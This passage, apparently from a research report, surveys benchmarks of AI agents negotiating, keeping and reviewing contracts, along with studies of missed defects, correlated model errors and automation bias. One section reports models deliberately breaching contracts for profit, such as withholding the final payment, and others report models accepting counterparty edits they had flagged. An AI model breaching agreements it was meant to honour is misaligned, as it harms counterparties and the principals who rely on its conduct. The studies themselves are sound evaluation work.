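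Because much of the firm's gain comes at the host's expense, the firm has a reason to search harder than is best for the two together. Tirole concludes that contracts can be too complete as well as too incomplete. *Satisficing Contracts* (Bolton and Faure-Grimaud, 2010) also finds that conflicts between the parties tend to make contracts excessively complete. Leaving a gap can therefore be sensible, because it is sometimes better to wait and see whether a problem arises. If AI makes searching easier, less effort is wasted, and it makes sense to look for more problems in advance.

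The host has little reason to help. In Tirole's model, when the buyer's incentive to search is excessive in this way, a seller who learns that the standard design is wrong does better to say nothing and charge for the change later. The firm's reviewing agent may therefore have to find the problem on its own, even if the host's agent has already noticed it.

Both agents have a reason to look for problems that would hurt both sides. But the second search adds little if both agents think of the same events, as two copies of one model might. If neither agent thinks of an event, neither will write a clause for it, however easy that clause would have been to draft. In *Courts of Law and Unforeseen Contingencies*, Anderlini, Felli and Postlewaite study the extreme case, in which the parties cannot write the event into their contract at all and a court later decides whether to void or uphold the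 contract.

### A supply contract between two agents

If contracts have gaps mainly because clauses take time and money to draft, agents that need almost none of either should add clauses when they are useful. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) partly tests this. Its test suite, ContractSim, is a two-stage game. In the first stage, a customer's agent and a caterer's agent negotiate a supply contract in ordinary language for up to 50 rounds. In the second, agents carry out a contract over eleven weeks, alternating six payments with five deliveries of pizza, pasta and soup.

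The game has six versions, which combine no, low or high uncertainty with smaller or larger gains from trade. When uncertainty is high, ingredient prices vary from week to week. A caterer who orders six units of mozzarella pays for all six but receives between three and six. Up to two units of each ingredient left over from the previous delivery also spoil. Only the caterer knows these odds. A useful contingency clause might let the caterer replace a missing pizza with two portions of pasta, make up a shortfall in the next delivery, or accept a smaller payment for an incomplete one.

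Sajja and colleagues used Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each model played both roles against all three, including a copy of itself, which made nine pairings. Each pairing played every version of the game three times, and 159 of the 162 negotiations ended in a contract. The researchers then calculated what each side could expect to earn if both honoured the contract and the caterer ordered ingredients sensibly, so a bad score reflects the terms of the deal rather than mistakes in carrying it out.

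With no or low uncertainty, every pairing's average contract left both sides better off than no deal. With high uncertainty, this was true of seven of the nine pairings when the gains from trade were larger, but only three when they were smaller. Each count is based on 27 negotiations, so the difference between seven and three may be partly luck. Across all six versions, about 15% of the 159 contracts left at least one side worse off than walking away. Four contracts contained figures that did not add up, which the agents on both sides had accepted.

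None of the contracts contained a contingency clause of the kinds above. The researchers calculated that such clauses could have made the parties better off under high uncertainty without making the contract less reliable. The contracts still worked fairly well. Under the best ordering plan, the caterer could expect to stay within the contract for 93.8% of the delivery rounds, averaged over all versions of the game.

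Drafting effort can't explain the missing clauses, because adding another sentence would have taken the agents almost no work. Lack of foresight can't explain them on the caterer's side either, because the caterer's instructions listed every source of uncertainty with its probabilities. The customer's instructions gave the rate at which the customer would swap pizza for pasta and soup. The caterer's agent may have kept quiet about spoilage to avoid looking unreliable, as in Spier's model, but the researchers did not test this.

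The instructions may also have contributed. They required every contract to state the prices, quantities and payments but did not mention contingencies, so the agents may have treated that list as everything a contract needs. If so, a company that gives its agent a short playbook could also get a contract that covers the items in the playbook and little else.

In a second set of negotiations, the researchers told each agent to be wary of the risk of default and added, "Consider adding contingency clauses." The agents added more of them, but the contracts became hardly more complete or more likely to succeed. A clause can also do harm. When the researchers generated 240 contracts for the second stage of the game, clauses that let the customer deduct the value of a shortfall turned 18 of them into deals that no longer benefited both sides. Counting the clauses an agent adds is therefore not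 enough, because the agent also has to work out how each one will affect both parties' later behaviour. That work is Tirole's search cost rather than the ink cost.

The models also did worse than a simple negotiating program, which starts with an ambitious target, makes random changes to the other side's last offer, and lowers its target as the deadline approaches. Even under high uncertainty, the program found deals that benefited both sides without revealing its private information. The comparison favors the program, because Sajja and colleagues ran it with many different walk-away points and plotted its best reliable contracts, whereas they averaged three contracts for each pair of models. Still, the program's results show that negotiators could reach good deals without sharing their private information.

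The catering game leaves out much of what produces gaps in real contracts. It has no courts or default rules, and the parties can't renegotiate. Real parties often can, which makes it less risky for them to leave something open. Every uncertain event in the game also has a known probability, so the experiment does not test what happens when neither model thinks of an event. It also does not isolate the effect of using the same model on both sides, because Sajja and colleagues report most of each model's results as averages over its opponents.

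### What the agents did after signing

The second stage of ContractSim tested whether agents keep to a contract. The researchers wrote 180 contracts for this stage instead of using the ones the agents had negotiated. These varied in how easy they were to fulfil and in which contingency clauses they contained. The researchers also replaced the opposing agent with a program, which in the main test honoured the contract until the agent broke it and then stopped cooperating.

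The models often broke the contract first. The table shows the share of games in which they did so and the share of those breaches that were deliberate.

| Model | First to breach, as customer | Deliberate | First to breach, as supplier | Deliberate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 27.2% | 89.6% | 41.7% | 89.3% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 44.4% | 96.3% | 16.1% | 27.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.0% | 94.9% | 28.9% | 50.0% |

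As a customer, GPT-5.6 Sol typically withheld the last payment once it had received all the food. It finished with an average of $366 in money and food, compared with $344 for a program that always paid a cooperative supplier. In one game, Claude Opus 5, as the supplier, stopped delivering because the remaining payments no longer covered the cost of ingredients.

The figures for deliberate breach are less certain than the breach rates. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, classified each breach in a single pass from the agent's recorded reasoning and actions. The classification leaves out 63 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 162 breaches as a customer because they had no usable reasoning. Most of Gemini's breaches as a supplier were planning failures, in which it meant to comply but ran out of ingredients or money. Less often, agents misread the contract and thought it allowed what they were doing. These misreadings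 accounted for 18% of GPT-5.6 Sol's classified breaches as a supplier.

Better drafting would not have prevented most of these breaches. The breach rate stayed about the same when contracts were easier to fulfil or contained more contingency clauses. A program that played the supplier and tried to comply broke the contract in only 2.8% of games, so bad luck with ingredients explains few of the models' breaches.

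The agents' instructions explain more. Each agent had to maximise its own profit or utility in a single deal, with no court and no future business, so withholding the last payment is profitable. Sajja and colleagues show how repeated dealing changes this. Let R be what a party earns from a contract that both sides honour, T what it earns by breaking one that the other side honours, and P what it earns once neither side cooperates. If the other side always notices a breach and never cooperates again, honouring the contract pays when δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P), where δ is the weight that the party gives to the next deal compared with the current one. If R is $100, T is $120 and P is zero, δ needs to be only one-sixth. A company that expects to deal with the same supplier again will usually meet that condition easily, but its agent needs to have that information.

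When the researchers told the agents to avoid breaking the contract first, or that they might lose future contracts with the same party if they breached, the breach rate fell to between 2.8% and 13.1%, but the agents also earned less. When given both instructions, the models' results as customers fell towards those of the compliant program, and as suppliers they did substantially worse than the program. Much of their earlier advantage had come from breaking contracts. A principal who cares only about immediate returns may therefore prefer to omit such instructions.

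The setting also affected how often some agents broke the contract first. Sajja and colleagues reran the same high-uncertainty game as a contract between an AI start-up and a hosting provider, renaming the goods and multiplying every sum by 1,000. Across both roles and all types of opponent, Claude Opus 5 broke the contract first in 32% of games in the catering version and 57% in the hosting version. GPT-5.6 Sol's share rose from 58% to 70%, while Gemini 3.6 Flash's barely changed. The incentives were the same in both versions, so an agent's conduct in one kind of deal is only a rough guide to its conduct in another.

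### Contracts in code and in ordinary language

A party can also make breach harder by having a computer enforce the contract. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) compares contracts written in code with contracts written in ordinary language. It tested six models, most from 2025, each paired with a copy of itself. In its test, CT-Bench, two players cross a small board of red and blue squares. Each move uses a chip of the square's colour, and one player has the red chips while the other has the blue ones. On some boards, neither player can reach the goal unless the other supplies chips for two of its moves. Players can promise to supply chips for each other's moves during the game, but can also break those promises.

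In some games, the players could negotiate a binding contract before they started. In the coded version, a separate model turned their conversation into a list of squares that each player would pay for. If both players approved the list, the game enforced it automatically. In the ordinary-language version, the conversation itself was the contract. A model acting as judge reread it at every turn and decided whether it covered the move.

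On the boards where each player needed the other, both reached the goal 79% of the time with coded contracts, 61% with no contract, and 46% with ordinary-language contracts.

Coded and ordinary-language contracts both covered about 2.6 squares per game on average, but the two players needed four between them. Both kinds were incomplete, so the players had to make further deals during the game. With coded contracts they proposed about three deals per game and accepted 1.4, but with ordinary-language contracts they proposed only 1.4 and accepted 0.7. When players with an ordinary-language contract refused a deal, they cited the contract as their reason 94% of the time, against 74% with a coded one. They seem to have believed that the contract already gave them what they needed. A gap that neither side notices can do more damage than having no contract, because players without a contract know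 they still have to make arrangements.

On boards where only one player could reach the goal alone, coded contracts raised the weaker player's average score by 68%, while the stronger player scored about the same as with no contract. Wyse and colleagues suggest that the stronger player's model may have failed to identify how to use its advantage and accepted a balanced deal instead.

The experiment is weak evidence that companies should write their contracts in code. The players with coded contracts also had to approve a short, exact list of what they had agreed, whereas the others had only the record of a conversation. The benefit may have come from that clear summary rather than from the code, and an ordinary signed contract already gives both parties a final text to read before they commit. For five of the six models, the researchers also ran each board only once with each type of contract.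 Wyse and colleagues warn that coded contracts may do less well in volatile conditions, where the parties cannot foresee every outcome. A program can move a chip when a player reaches a listed square, but it has no instruction to carry out if the host shuts its data centre and the contract doesn't mention closures.

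## Which contract defects do AI reviewers fail to find?

A hosting contract that doesn't mention data-centre closures does little harm if the buyer's reviewer notices the gap before anyone signs. An AI reviewer's chance of noticing a defect depends on the kind of defect, and especially on how many parts of the contract the reviewer has to compare. Two agents on opposite sides may miss different defects, but it helps to know first what a single agent misses.

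### Four kinds of defect

An agent can spot some bad clauses without reading the rest of the contract. If clause 7 lets the host change the service at any time, the bookkeeping firm's agent needs to read only that clause to object.

When a contract omits a term, the agent has no wording to object to. It must already have an idea of what a hosting contract should contain to notice that the contract has no forum clause, or no notice period for closing the data centre.

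Changing a definition changes the meaning of clauses elsewhere. Suppose clause 1 defines "Customer Data" as the records on the host's live servers. Schedule 4 still lifts the liability cap for breaches of Customer Data, but the definition doesn't cover backups, so if a thief copies those, the firm can claim only $60,000. To find this defect, the agent has to apply the definition on page 2 when it reads the schedule on page 38.

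When two distant sections of a contract contradict each other, each looks normal on its own. Suppose clause 12 applied the liability cap to every claim "without exception", while Schedule 4 lifted it for data breaches. After a $300,000 breach, a court would have to decide which provision applies.

Some defects belong to more than one kind. For example, the host's "gross negligence" edit to Schedule 4 is visible on its own but also changes what clause 12 covers.

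### Tests with planted defects

Researchers usually test a reviewer by introducing defects into contracts and counting how many it finds. *Better Call CLAUSE* (Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2025) did this on a large scale. It used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to produce more than 7,500 altered versions of contracts from two public collections, one of about 510 commercial contracts and one of about 607 agreements, mostly non-disclosure agreements. The model introduced vague wording, omissions, inconsistent terms, structural flaws such as broken cross-references, and direct contradictions. Some changes conflicted with another part of the contract and others with American law. A second Gemini model discarded weak alterations. Three language-processing researchers then checked a quarter of the data and accepted nearly 99% of that sample.

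In the first test, four models answered yes or no when asked whether a contract contained any discrepancy. The table shows how often they answered yes for the commercial contracts, where the planted defect conflicted with another part of the document. The last row is calculated from the published accuracy and precision figures.

| Planted defect | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.3 70B |
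|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural flaw | 53.3% | 83.2% | 92.0% | 67.8% |
| Contradiction | 51.7% | 80.5% | 90.1% | 68.8% |
| Vague wording | 51.3% | 80.2% | 91.9% | 71.5% |
| Inconsistent term | 46.9% | 74.4% | 91.4% | 68.9% |
| Omission | 48.7% | 72.1% | 95.8% | 67.5% |
| None (original contract) | about 82% | about 73% | about 95% | about 88% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged almost all of the altered contracts, but it also flagged about 95% of the unaltered ones (last row). Gemini 2.0 Flash did slightly better. It flagged contracts with structural flaws, contradictions or vague wording somewhat more often than the originals, but inconsistent terms and omissions made almost no difference to its answers. The other two models flagged the originals more often than the altered versions, which suggests that the yes-or-no question was a poor test. The originals are also real contracts and may have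 defects of their own, so some of the apparent false alarms may have been correct.

In a harder test, the models had to mark each faulty passage and explain the problem. Their explanations scored around four out of five for clarity, but mostly between 1.5 and 2.5 for completeness. When a change conflicted with the law, the models named the right law less than 14% of the time. Showing them a worked example first reduced missed defects but increased false alarms.

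All four models are old, and three were small, cheap versions even in 2025. A newer benchmark, *ContractScrub* (Bang, Fielding and colleagues, 2026), gives a better idea of what leading models can do. Experienced lawyers wrote its contracts with the kinds of errors that a lawyer looks for in a final check before signing. *Thomson* (2026), which uses the same benchmark, describes 44 contracts with 3,014 items to find. Half of these are defined terms that the model has to list. The rest are errors, including 689 capitalised terms with no definition, 317 defined terms without their capital letter and 130 references to the wrong party. Bang and colleagues report that only one leading model reached an average recall of 0.75, meaning it found three-quarters of the items when every category counts equally.

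A missing capital letter is often harmless, but if the host promises to restore the "Services" within four hours and a later clause mentions only "services", the parties can argue about whether the promise applies. These errors should be among the easiest to find, since a reviewer can identify them from the contract alone, without knowing the market.

AI reviewers can struggle to explain why a clause is bad for a particular client, even when the problem is visible in the clause itself. *XLaw-JP-27B* (2026) tested a small model specialised in Japanese law by giving it single clauses from official template contracts and asking for the risks, the points to negotiate and a better version. The model covered 24% of the points on checklists drawn from the official commentary, but scored 83% when it drafted whole contracts from a list of agreed terms. A model that can draft a decent contract may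 therefore be much weaker at criticising one, although the drafting test used only six contracts and a reasonable reviewer might not raise every point on a checklist.

### The faults that drafting agents leave behind

A reviewing agent mostly needs to catch the mistakes that drafting agents tend to make. In *Beyond Accuracy and Surface Fluency*, Narayanan and Singh (2026) asked four inexpensive models to write 22 types of clause for contracts with businesses, consumers and governments. Each prompt targeted one of 34 possible failures, such as a missing exception or an unsuitable choice of law. A panel of three models then scored each clause on nine aspects, from 1 (ready to use) to 5 (likely to end in litigation), and the clause's overall score was the worst of the nine.

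Of 8,869 clauses, 24% were ready to use and 17% generally safe. Another 36% were ambiguous or risky, and 23% were seriously flawed or possibly unenforceable. Only seven clauses received the worst score. GPT-5.4 Nano did best, with 13% of clauses in the two worst categories, compared with 26% for both Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen 3.5 Flash and 28% for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Contracts with consumers had the most serious flaws.

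The typical faults would matter a great deal in a hosting contract. Liability clauses excluded too much or omitted the usual exception for fraud. Outage clauses gave the customer weak remedies and let the provider change the service at will. Termination clauses omitted the period for fixing a breach and the parties' duties after the contract ends. Security clauses promised "industry-standard security measures" without naming a standard or requiring the provider to report security breaches. One dispute clause provided only that disputes "shall be resolved appropriately between the parties", without specifying a court or arbitrator.

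Many of the defects that AI reviewers miss are omissions inside clauses that otherwise read well. A reviewer that only checks whether the contract has a termination clause won't notice if that clause is missing something. In the CLAUSE test, Gemini 2.0 Flash could not distinguish contracts with certain defects, including omissions, from undamaged contracts. A playbook can help if it lists what each clause must contain as well as which clauses the contract must have.

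The percentages probably overstate how often models draft badly, because the prompts were designed to expose problems and one bad score out of nine was enough to fail a clause. Narayanan and Singh did not tie the clauses to one country's law, and people checked only about a tenth of the scores. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite was both a drafter and one of the three judges, but its drafts scored worst, so it doesn't seem to have favoured them much. The models wrote one clause at a time, so the study couldn't test for contradictions between clauses.

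### When several agents share one contract

Many AI products answer one request with several agents. A controlling program divides the document, each agent reads its part, and the program combines their findings into one report. *A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint* (Fukui, 2026) tests how this process affects the detection of contradictions that a reader can see only by comparing two distant sections.

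In the experiment, Fukui planted four contradictions in each of four long documents: a fund prospectus, a software licence and joint development agreement, and specifications for a clinical platform and a cloud service. In the licence agreement, one section capped an indemnity at 200%, while another removed the cap for data breaches. One clause sent all disputes to arbitration in Singapore, but another gave the Tokyo District Court exclusive jurisdiction over termination disputes. The agreement also required full disclosure of claims while imposing a five-year duty of secrecy with a 300% penalty. One clause let each party exploit jointly owned inventions freely, but another required written consent.

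Fukui compared a single agent that received the whole document with five workers that each received a fixed set of sections and had no information about the others. The test covered ten configurations of nine models. In each condition, each configuration produced 40 reviews, with 160 chances to find a contradiction. Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, compared each report with the answer key. The last column shows how often the five workers reported a contradiction in clean copies of the documents.

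| Model | Missed by one reader | Missed by five workers | False alarms, five workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20.6% | 94.4% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 22.4% | 97.5% | 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.8% | 94.4% | 4.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22.5% | 86.2% | 6.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, extended reasoning | 23.1% | 73.8% | 9.4% |
| GPT-5 | 28.1% | 98.8% | 3.1% |
| Grok-4 | 21.2% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
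| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35.6% | 98.1% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 38.1% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 95.6% | 100.0% | 0.0% |

Llama found hardly any of the contradictions, even when it had the whole document. The other models found between 62% and 79% of them when a single reader did the review, but at most 26% when five workers did it.

A contract with 60 clauses has 1,770 possible pairs of clauses (60 × 59 ÷ 2). If five workers split the contract and read twelve clauses each, each worker can compare 66 pairs, so together they cover 330, or 19%. If each worker reads a continuous stretch, nobody compares clauses that are twelve or more positions apart.

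In the hosting deal, the worker with clause 12 reads a cap of twelve months' fees, which is normal for the market, and approves it. The worker with Schedule 4 reads an exception for data breaches caused by gross negligence and approves that too. The program that writes the report might notice the problem if both workers quoted the exact wording. If they pass on only "standard liability cap" and "includes a data-breach exception", the firm's owner will read in the report that the contract covers data breaches. A more capable model can't fix this if it receives the same summaries.

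Some failures apparently occur because relevant information reaches at least one agent but gets lost before the final report. In one review of the licence agreement by Claude Opus 4.7, an agent compared several sections in its private notes and described the contract as "mutual on the surface" but one-sided underneath. The final report mentioned none of the four contradictions. Giving agents more of the text therefore won't always be enough.

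The later Claude models missed fewer contradictions, partly because they reported defects more readily. Fukui separates this effect from the ability to detect defects, using standard measures from signal-detection theory. If H is the share of real defects a reviewer reports, F is its false-alarm rate, and z converts each rate into a position on the normal curve, then sensitivity is z(H) − z(F) and the reporting threshold is −½[z(H) + z(F)]. Between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 with extended reasoning, the threshold fell from 1.86 to 0.96, while sensitivity rose only from 0.59 to 0.66. Fukui connects this to Anthropic's alignment training, but successive models differ in many other ways, and the experiment doesn't show which differences mattered.

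The original experiment also used the wrong labels to assign sections to workers. They came from an earlier project and did not match the four documents. Fukui discovered this before submitting the paper and repeated part of the experiment with correct labels, making sure that the two halves of every contradiction went to different workers. Detection fell from 87.5% (70 of 80) with one reader to 15.0% (12 of 80) with five workers, so the wrong labels are unlikely to have caused the original result. But the rerun covered only Claude Opus 4.7 without extended reasoning, and only the prospectus and the clinical specification. It did not include the one document that is a commercial contract.

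This study also has a single author and covers sixteen contradictions in four documents. Fukui cut every report off at 8,000 characters before scoring it, so a contradiction mentioned after that point would have counted as missed. The size of the drop could be quite different in a commercial product, especially one that lets its agents exchange text or gives one of them the whole contract at the end.

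Customers usually can't see which method a product uses. Fukui calls hidden division of work a common default but gives no figures. Vals AI's *Harvey Assistant* (2025), a profile of a leading legal product, reports between 30 and 1,500 model calls per query. An agent may still read the whole document when a query uses many calls, but buyers have good reason to ask whether one does.

Other tools look specifically for contradictions. *ContraVis* (2026) shows a lawyer possible contradictions with the relevant passages highlighted, and lets the lawyer mark each one as real, false or a legitimate exception. *Automated Consistency Analysis for Legal Contracts* (2025) describes ContractCheck, a program that applies fixed consistency checks to agreements for buying companies. It found all five inconsistencies that its developers had planted in a realistic agreement. This was a small test on a type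 of contract the program was designed for, but fixed checks don't skip a comparison just because the text looks normal.

### How lawyers compare

Lawyers miss defects too, so an AI reviewer's misses matter most where a lawyer would have done better. In a Vals AI study published in February 2025, lawyers beat every AI tool at redlining, according to Law360's *Harvey Leads In Benchmarking Study Against Human Lawyers*. Intellek's *Legal AI in 2025* reports that the lawyers scored 79.7%. Harvey's product matched or beat them in all its other tasks. These results are almost two years old, and current models would probably do better.

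micro1, a company that tests and trains AI models, has compared newer models with lawyers' own edits. Its RedlineBench consists of three simulated negotiations over business software, each with four rounds of redlines. Lawyers negotiated the deals and wrote criteria for the changes they considered most important. The models then had to mark up the contract at each stage, and three AI judges applied the lawyers' criteria. GPT-5.5 met 50.5% of them, Claude Fable 5 47.3%, Gemini 3.5 Flash 45.1% and Claude Opus 4.8 44.4%.

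The models scored lowest in the first round, between 18% and 30%, although the lawyers agreed most in that round about what mattered. A model reviewing a first-round draft has no earlier redlines to show which clauses are disputed. The bookkeeping firm's agent has none either when it receives the host's form.

A model can also notice a bad change and accept it anyway. It might, for example, highlight the words "gross negligence" in Schedule 4 and still leave them in. The models passed 80% to 99% of the time when the criteria required keeping the counterparty's edit, but only 6% to 50% of the time when the criteria required rejecting it. This bias toward accepting edits persisted in the two scenarios that did not tell the model to close the deal on almost any terms.

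RedlineBench doesn't show that lawyers would do twice as well, because micro1 reports no score for a lawyer graded against other lawyers' criteria, and two good lawyers often choose to contest different points. The company also has an interest in showing that models need more training.

Lawyers have done less well on more routine work. In a drafting test covered by Artificial Lawyer's *AI Tools Sometimes Better Than Human Lawyers* (2025), experienced lawyers produced a reliable first draft in 56.7% of tasks, and several AI tools did at least as well. The lawyers were in-house commercial lawyers working on the same tasks as the tools, according to LawSites' *AI Tools Match or Exceed Human Lawyers in Contract Drafting Benchmark Study* (2025). *Better Bill GPT* (2025) tested how well lawyers and AI models check law firms' invoices against billing rules. Experienced lawyers made the right decision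 at most 72% of the time, and the best model did so 92% of the time. Invoices are much simpler than contracts, but a playbook review also partly involves comparing text with written rules.

Signed contracts also indicate what lawyers miss. Spellbook's *Humans Hallucinate Too. 60% of SEC-Filed Contracts Contain Errors* reports drafting issues in six out of ten publicly filed contracts. Many were minor, but Spellbook rated one in 40 as high-risk, meaning it substantially changed the agreement to at least one party's disadvantage. The study covered more than 3,000 contracts, according to Canadian Lawyer's *Analysis of over 3,000 contracts finds 60 percent had drafting errors*. Spellbook sells software that finds such errors, so it benefits from a high count. But these were mostly contracts between companies that could afford lawyers, and the errors were still there at signing.

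None of these studies tested lawyers and current models on the same contracts with planted defects. Models seem better at checking for issues someone has listed than at deciding which issues matter.

### Do people catch what the AI gets wrong?

The usual safeguard is for a lawyer to check the agent's work. But people sometimes trust automated systems too much and ignore evidence that they are wrong, which is called automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions while labelling data. Participants corrected fewer mistakes when corrections took extra effort or when they had a more favourable view of AI. Contract review also makes accepting a suggestion easier than checking it, because accepting an agent's redline takes a click, while checking a schedule against the rest of a forty-page contract takes much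 longer.

Lawyers may do better than the people in such experiments. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reviewed studies of automation bias and found that many of those that detected the bias had tested online workers with no stake in the task. When experts did work that resembled their real jobs, the bias was much weaker or absent. But *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) describes lawyers, including a senior Australian barrister in a murder case, who filed court documents citing judgments that an AI system had invented and that a quick search would have exposed. These cases show that experts sometimes don't check AI output, but not how often.

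People may become more careful after experiencing a failure. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) surveyed 380 Indian law students and found that those who had come across invented citations reported checking AI output more often. People learn this caution much more slowly, if at all, from missed contract defects.

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on legal work. A default judgment is a ruling against someone who never responded to a lawsuit. Sixty-six law students checked debt cases against seven legal requirements. Each case had about 55 pages, and students had at most ten minutes to review it. They did half of the reviews with an AI assistant, which marked each requirement as satisfied or not and quoted the pages it relied on. With the assistant, accuracy on the average requirement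 rose by 5.3 percentage points and review time fell by 26%. The students corrected most of the assistant's mistakes, but in a few cases they accepted a wrong answer where students without the assistant had answered correctly.

One requirement is that the plaintiff's final request must not exceed what the original complaint asked for. A violation resembles a contradiction between distant sections of a contract. Students working alone caught 61% of the 18 violations, and those with the assistant caught 94%. Both groups caught only half of the six gaps in the record of who had owned the debt. The samples are small, and the study tested law students checking court files, not lawyers negotiating a contract.

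The assistant also had two advantages over an ordinary contract reviewer. Its developers had told it which documents to compare, and it gave an answer for every requirement, so students could check its reasons even when it had found nothing wrong. A reviewing agent that lists only problems gives a lawyer nothing to check when it misses one. A company could copy this design by adding a question to its playbook, such as "Does any schedule change the liability cap?", and requiring the agent to quote both passages, but the check would still depend on someone thinking of the question.

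## Do similar models miss the same things?

The buyer's agent is a weaker check on the host's draft if both agents tend to miss the same defects. Researchers have measured how much different models' errors overlap, though on tasks other than contract review.

### How often both reviewers miss a defect

Suppose two reviewers each miss a share p of all defects, and let r be the correlation between their misses. If r is 0, one reviewer's miss tells you nothing about the other's. If r is 1, they miss exactly the same defects. The probability that both miss a given defect is

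p² + r·p(1 − p)

The p² is the overlap that chance alone would produce, and the rest comes from correlated errors.

Arbel and Hoffman's experiment with hidden contract terms had a 13% error rate and an average correlation of 0.54. With these realistic values, both reviewers miss 7.8% of defects (0.0169 + 0.54 × 0.1131), compared with 1.7% for independent reviewers and 13% for identical ones. The second reviewer catches about 40% of what the first one missed, whereas an independent reviewer would catch 87%.

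A correlation measured over a mixed set of items is partly due to some items being hard for everyone. A contradiction between clause 12 and Schedule 4 is harder to see than one bad clause, so even two lawyers with different training would tend to miss it together. The cause of the overlap doesn't change the 7.8%, but it does affect the remedy. Replacing one agent with a different model can reduce overlap from similar training, but not overlap from defects that are hard for any reader. Two lawyers would also probably both miss more than 1.7%, so that figure is too strict a standard for two agents.

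### Guessing a hidden clause

Arbel and Hoffman first used three contracts from American court files. In each, they hid one clause, described a dispute that the clause would settle, and asked readers to choose among four outcomes. One contract was between a rapper and a talent agency, and the dispute arose when an injury forced the rapper to cancel a show. The hidden clause still gave the agency its commission unless the agency's own gross negligence had caused the cancellation.

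The 465 members of the public who took part chose correctly 55% of the time, and 77 law students did slightly better. Guessing would give 25%. The earlier 59% figure for lawyers comes from 48 lawyers and judges with a median of 18.5 years in practice. The models' 88% is an average over six models from six developers, each run 20 times. Their scores ranged from 70% for GLM 5.1 to 100% for Claude Opus 4.6.

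One pair of questions concerned a supply agreement between a bottle manufacturer and a tea company. The tea company had said it expected to need 110,000 extra bottles, then refused to take them. The models did about as well as the public, and better than the lawyers, on whether the tea company had to pay. The second question asked what price the manufacturer could charge. Under the hidden clause, it could choose between the current market price and the cost of raw materials plus storage. None of the 84 model runs that had answered the first question correctly got this one right, and 81 chose the price listed at the start of the contract. People did much better. Each model ran only 20 times, so at least five of the six must have made the same mistake.

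Three contracts are too few to show how often this happens, so Arbel and Hoffman repeated the test on 119 commercial contracts from American securities filings, almost all from 2025 and 2026. The same six models each made one prediction per contract. Overall, 87% of the predictions were right, and each model's accuracy was between 84% and 92%.

The six models' errors overlapped heavily. All six were right on 87 contracts and all six were wrong on five. If they had made errors independently at the same rate, all six would have been right on about 52 contracts, and there would almost never be even one that all six got wrong. Those five contracts account for about a third of all the errors, and on two of them all six models chose the same wrong answer. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.36 to 0.75.

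Arbel and Hoffman asked a model to classify each hidden clause by whether it followed or reversed the usual market or legal default, and it classified all five of these clauses as reversals. One let a licensee pass its rights on to anyone without the licensor's consent. Across all the contracts, the models were right 93.6% of the time on clauses that followed the default and 59.8% on clauses that reversed it. Arbel and Hoffman treat this difference as suggestive, because they grouped the clauses this way after seeing the results and expert reviewers might classify some of them differently.

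Pooling the two groups also inflates the correlation between the models' errors, because one group is harder. If every clause belonged to one of the two groups, about 22 of the 119 reversed a default. Even if the models' errors were independent within each group, the pooled correlation would be about 0.16. That is well short of 0.54, so the difference in difficulty explains only part of the overlap. The difference also makes an average miss rate misleading for off-market terms. With a 40% error rate, two models would both be wrong on 16% of such terms even if their errors were independent.

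### From hidden clauses to visible ones

Unlike the models in this experiment, a reviewing agent can normally see the clause. An agent that expects a licence to require consent for sublicensing will guess wrong if a hidden clause allows sublicensing to anyone. If it can see that clause, the same expectation may help it notice that the term is unusual. So 59.8% isn't the rate at which models catch off-market terms they can see, and 0.54 isn't a measured correlation between contract reviewers.

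Other results from the experiment suggest that strong expectations can also interfere with how models read a contract. When Arbel and Hoffman gave the models only a contract's title, the models did as well on the bottle and legal-fee disputes as they had with the full text. When the researchers rewrote the visible terms of all three contracts to favour the other party, accuracy fell to 60%, because the models' predictions did not shift far enough. An agent that relies this much on what such contracts usually contain might read an ordinary meaning into an unusual clause.

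The experiment most resembles real review when an agent sees only part of a contract. An agent that reads Schedule 4 without clause 12 has to guess how the liability cap works, and two copies of one model will probably make the same guess.

### When the definition is out of sight

Wu and Xiao (2026) tested a common case of this problem in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*. Contracts often give a familiar word a special meaning, and an agent that receives only selected passages may not see the definition. In one distribution agreement, "Trademarks" means only the names in an exhibit. A model that reads a clause about unauthorised use of the Trademarks without this definition may think the distributor must also report the use of similar names that are not in the exhibit. When Wu and Xiao used search tools to select passages from contracts, the passages included the relevant definition only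 29% to 44% of the time.

Researchers asked models multiple-choice questions with and without the definitions. Some questions used an artificial vocabulary for a trading desk and a restaurant group, so the researchers could control what each word meant. Without definitions, DeepSeek V4 Flash was wrong on 44% of questions about familiar words with a new meaning, 25% about invented words and 15% about words with their usual meaning. "Customer Data" in the hosting contract belongs to the first and most difficult group, because its definition leaves out backups.

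DeepSeek V4 Flash often repeated its mistakes. It got 229 of 761 questions wrong on its first attempt. When it was asked each question ten more times, with some randomness in the answers, it gave the same wrong answer all ten times on 93 of the 229. A majority vote of the ten answers was still wrong on 142. This suggests that if both parties used copies of one model, the second copy would correct some of the first one's mistakes but repeat many others.

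A different model still made most of the same errors. DeepSeek V4 Flash made 78% of the errors that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made on the artificial vocabulary, when 29% would be expected if their errors were independent. On questions about the jargon of Reddit communities, the newer DeepSeek V4.1 Flash made 70% of GPT-6 Astra's errors, against an expected 30%. Wu and Xiao did not measure this overlap on contracts.

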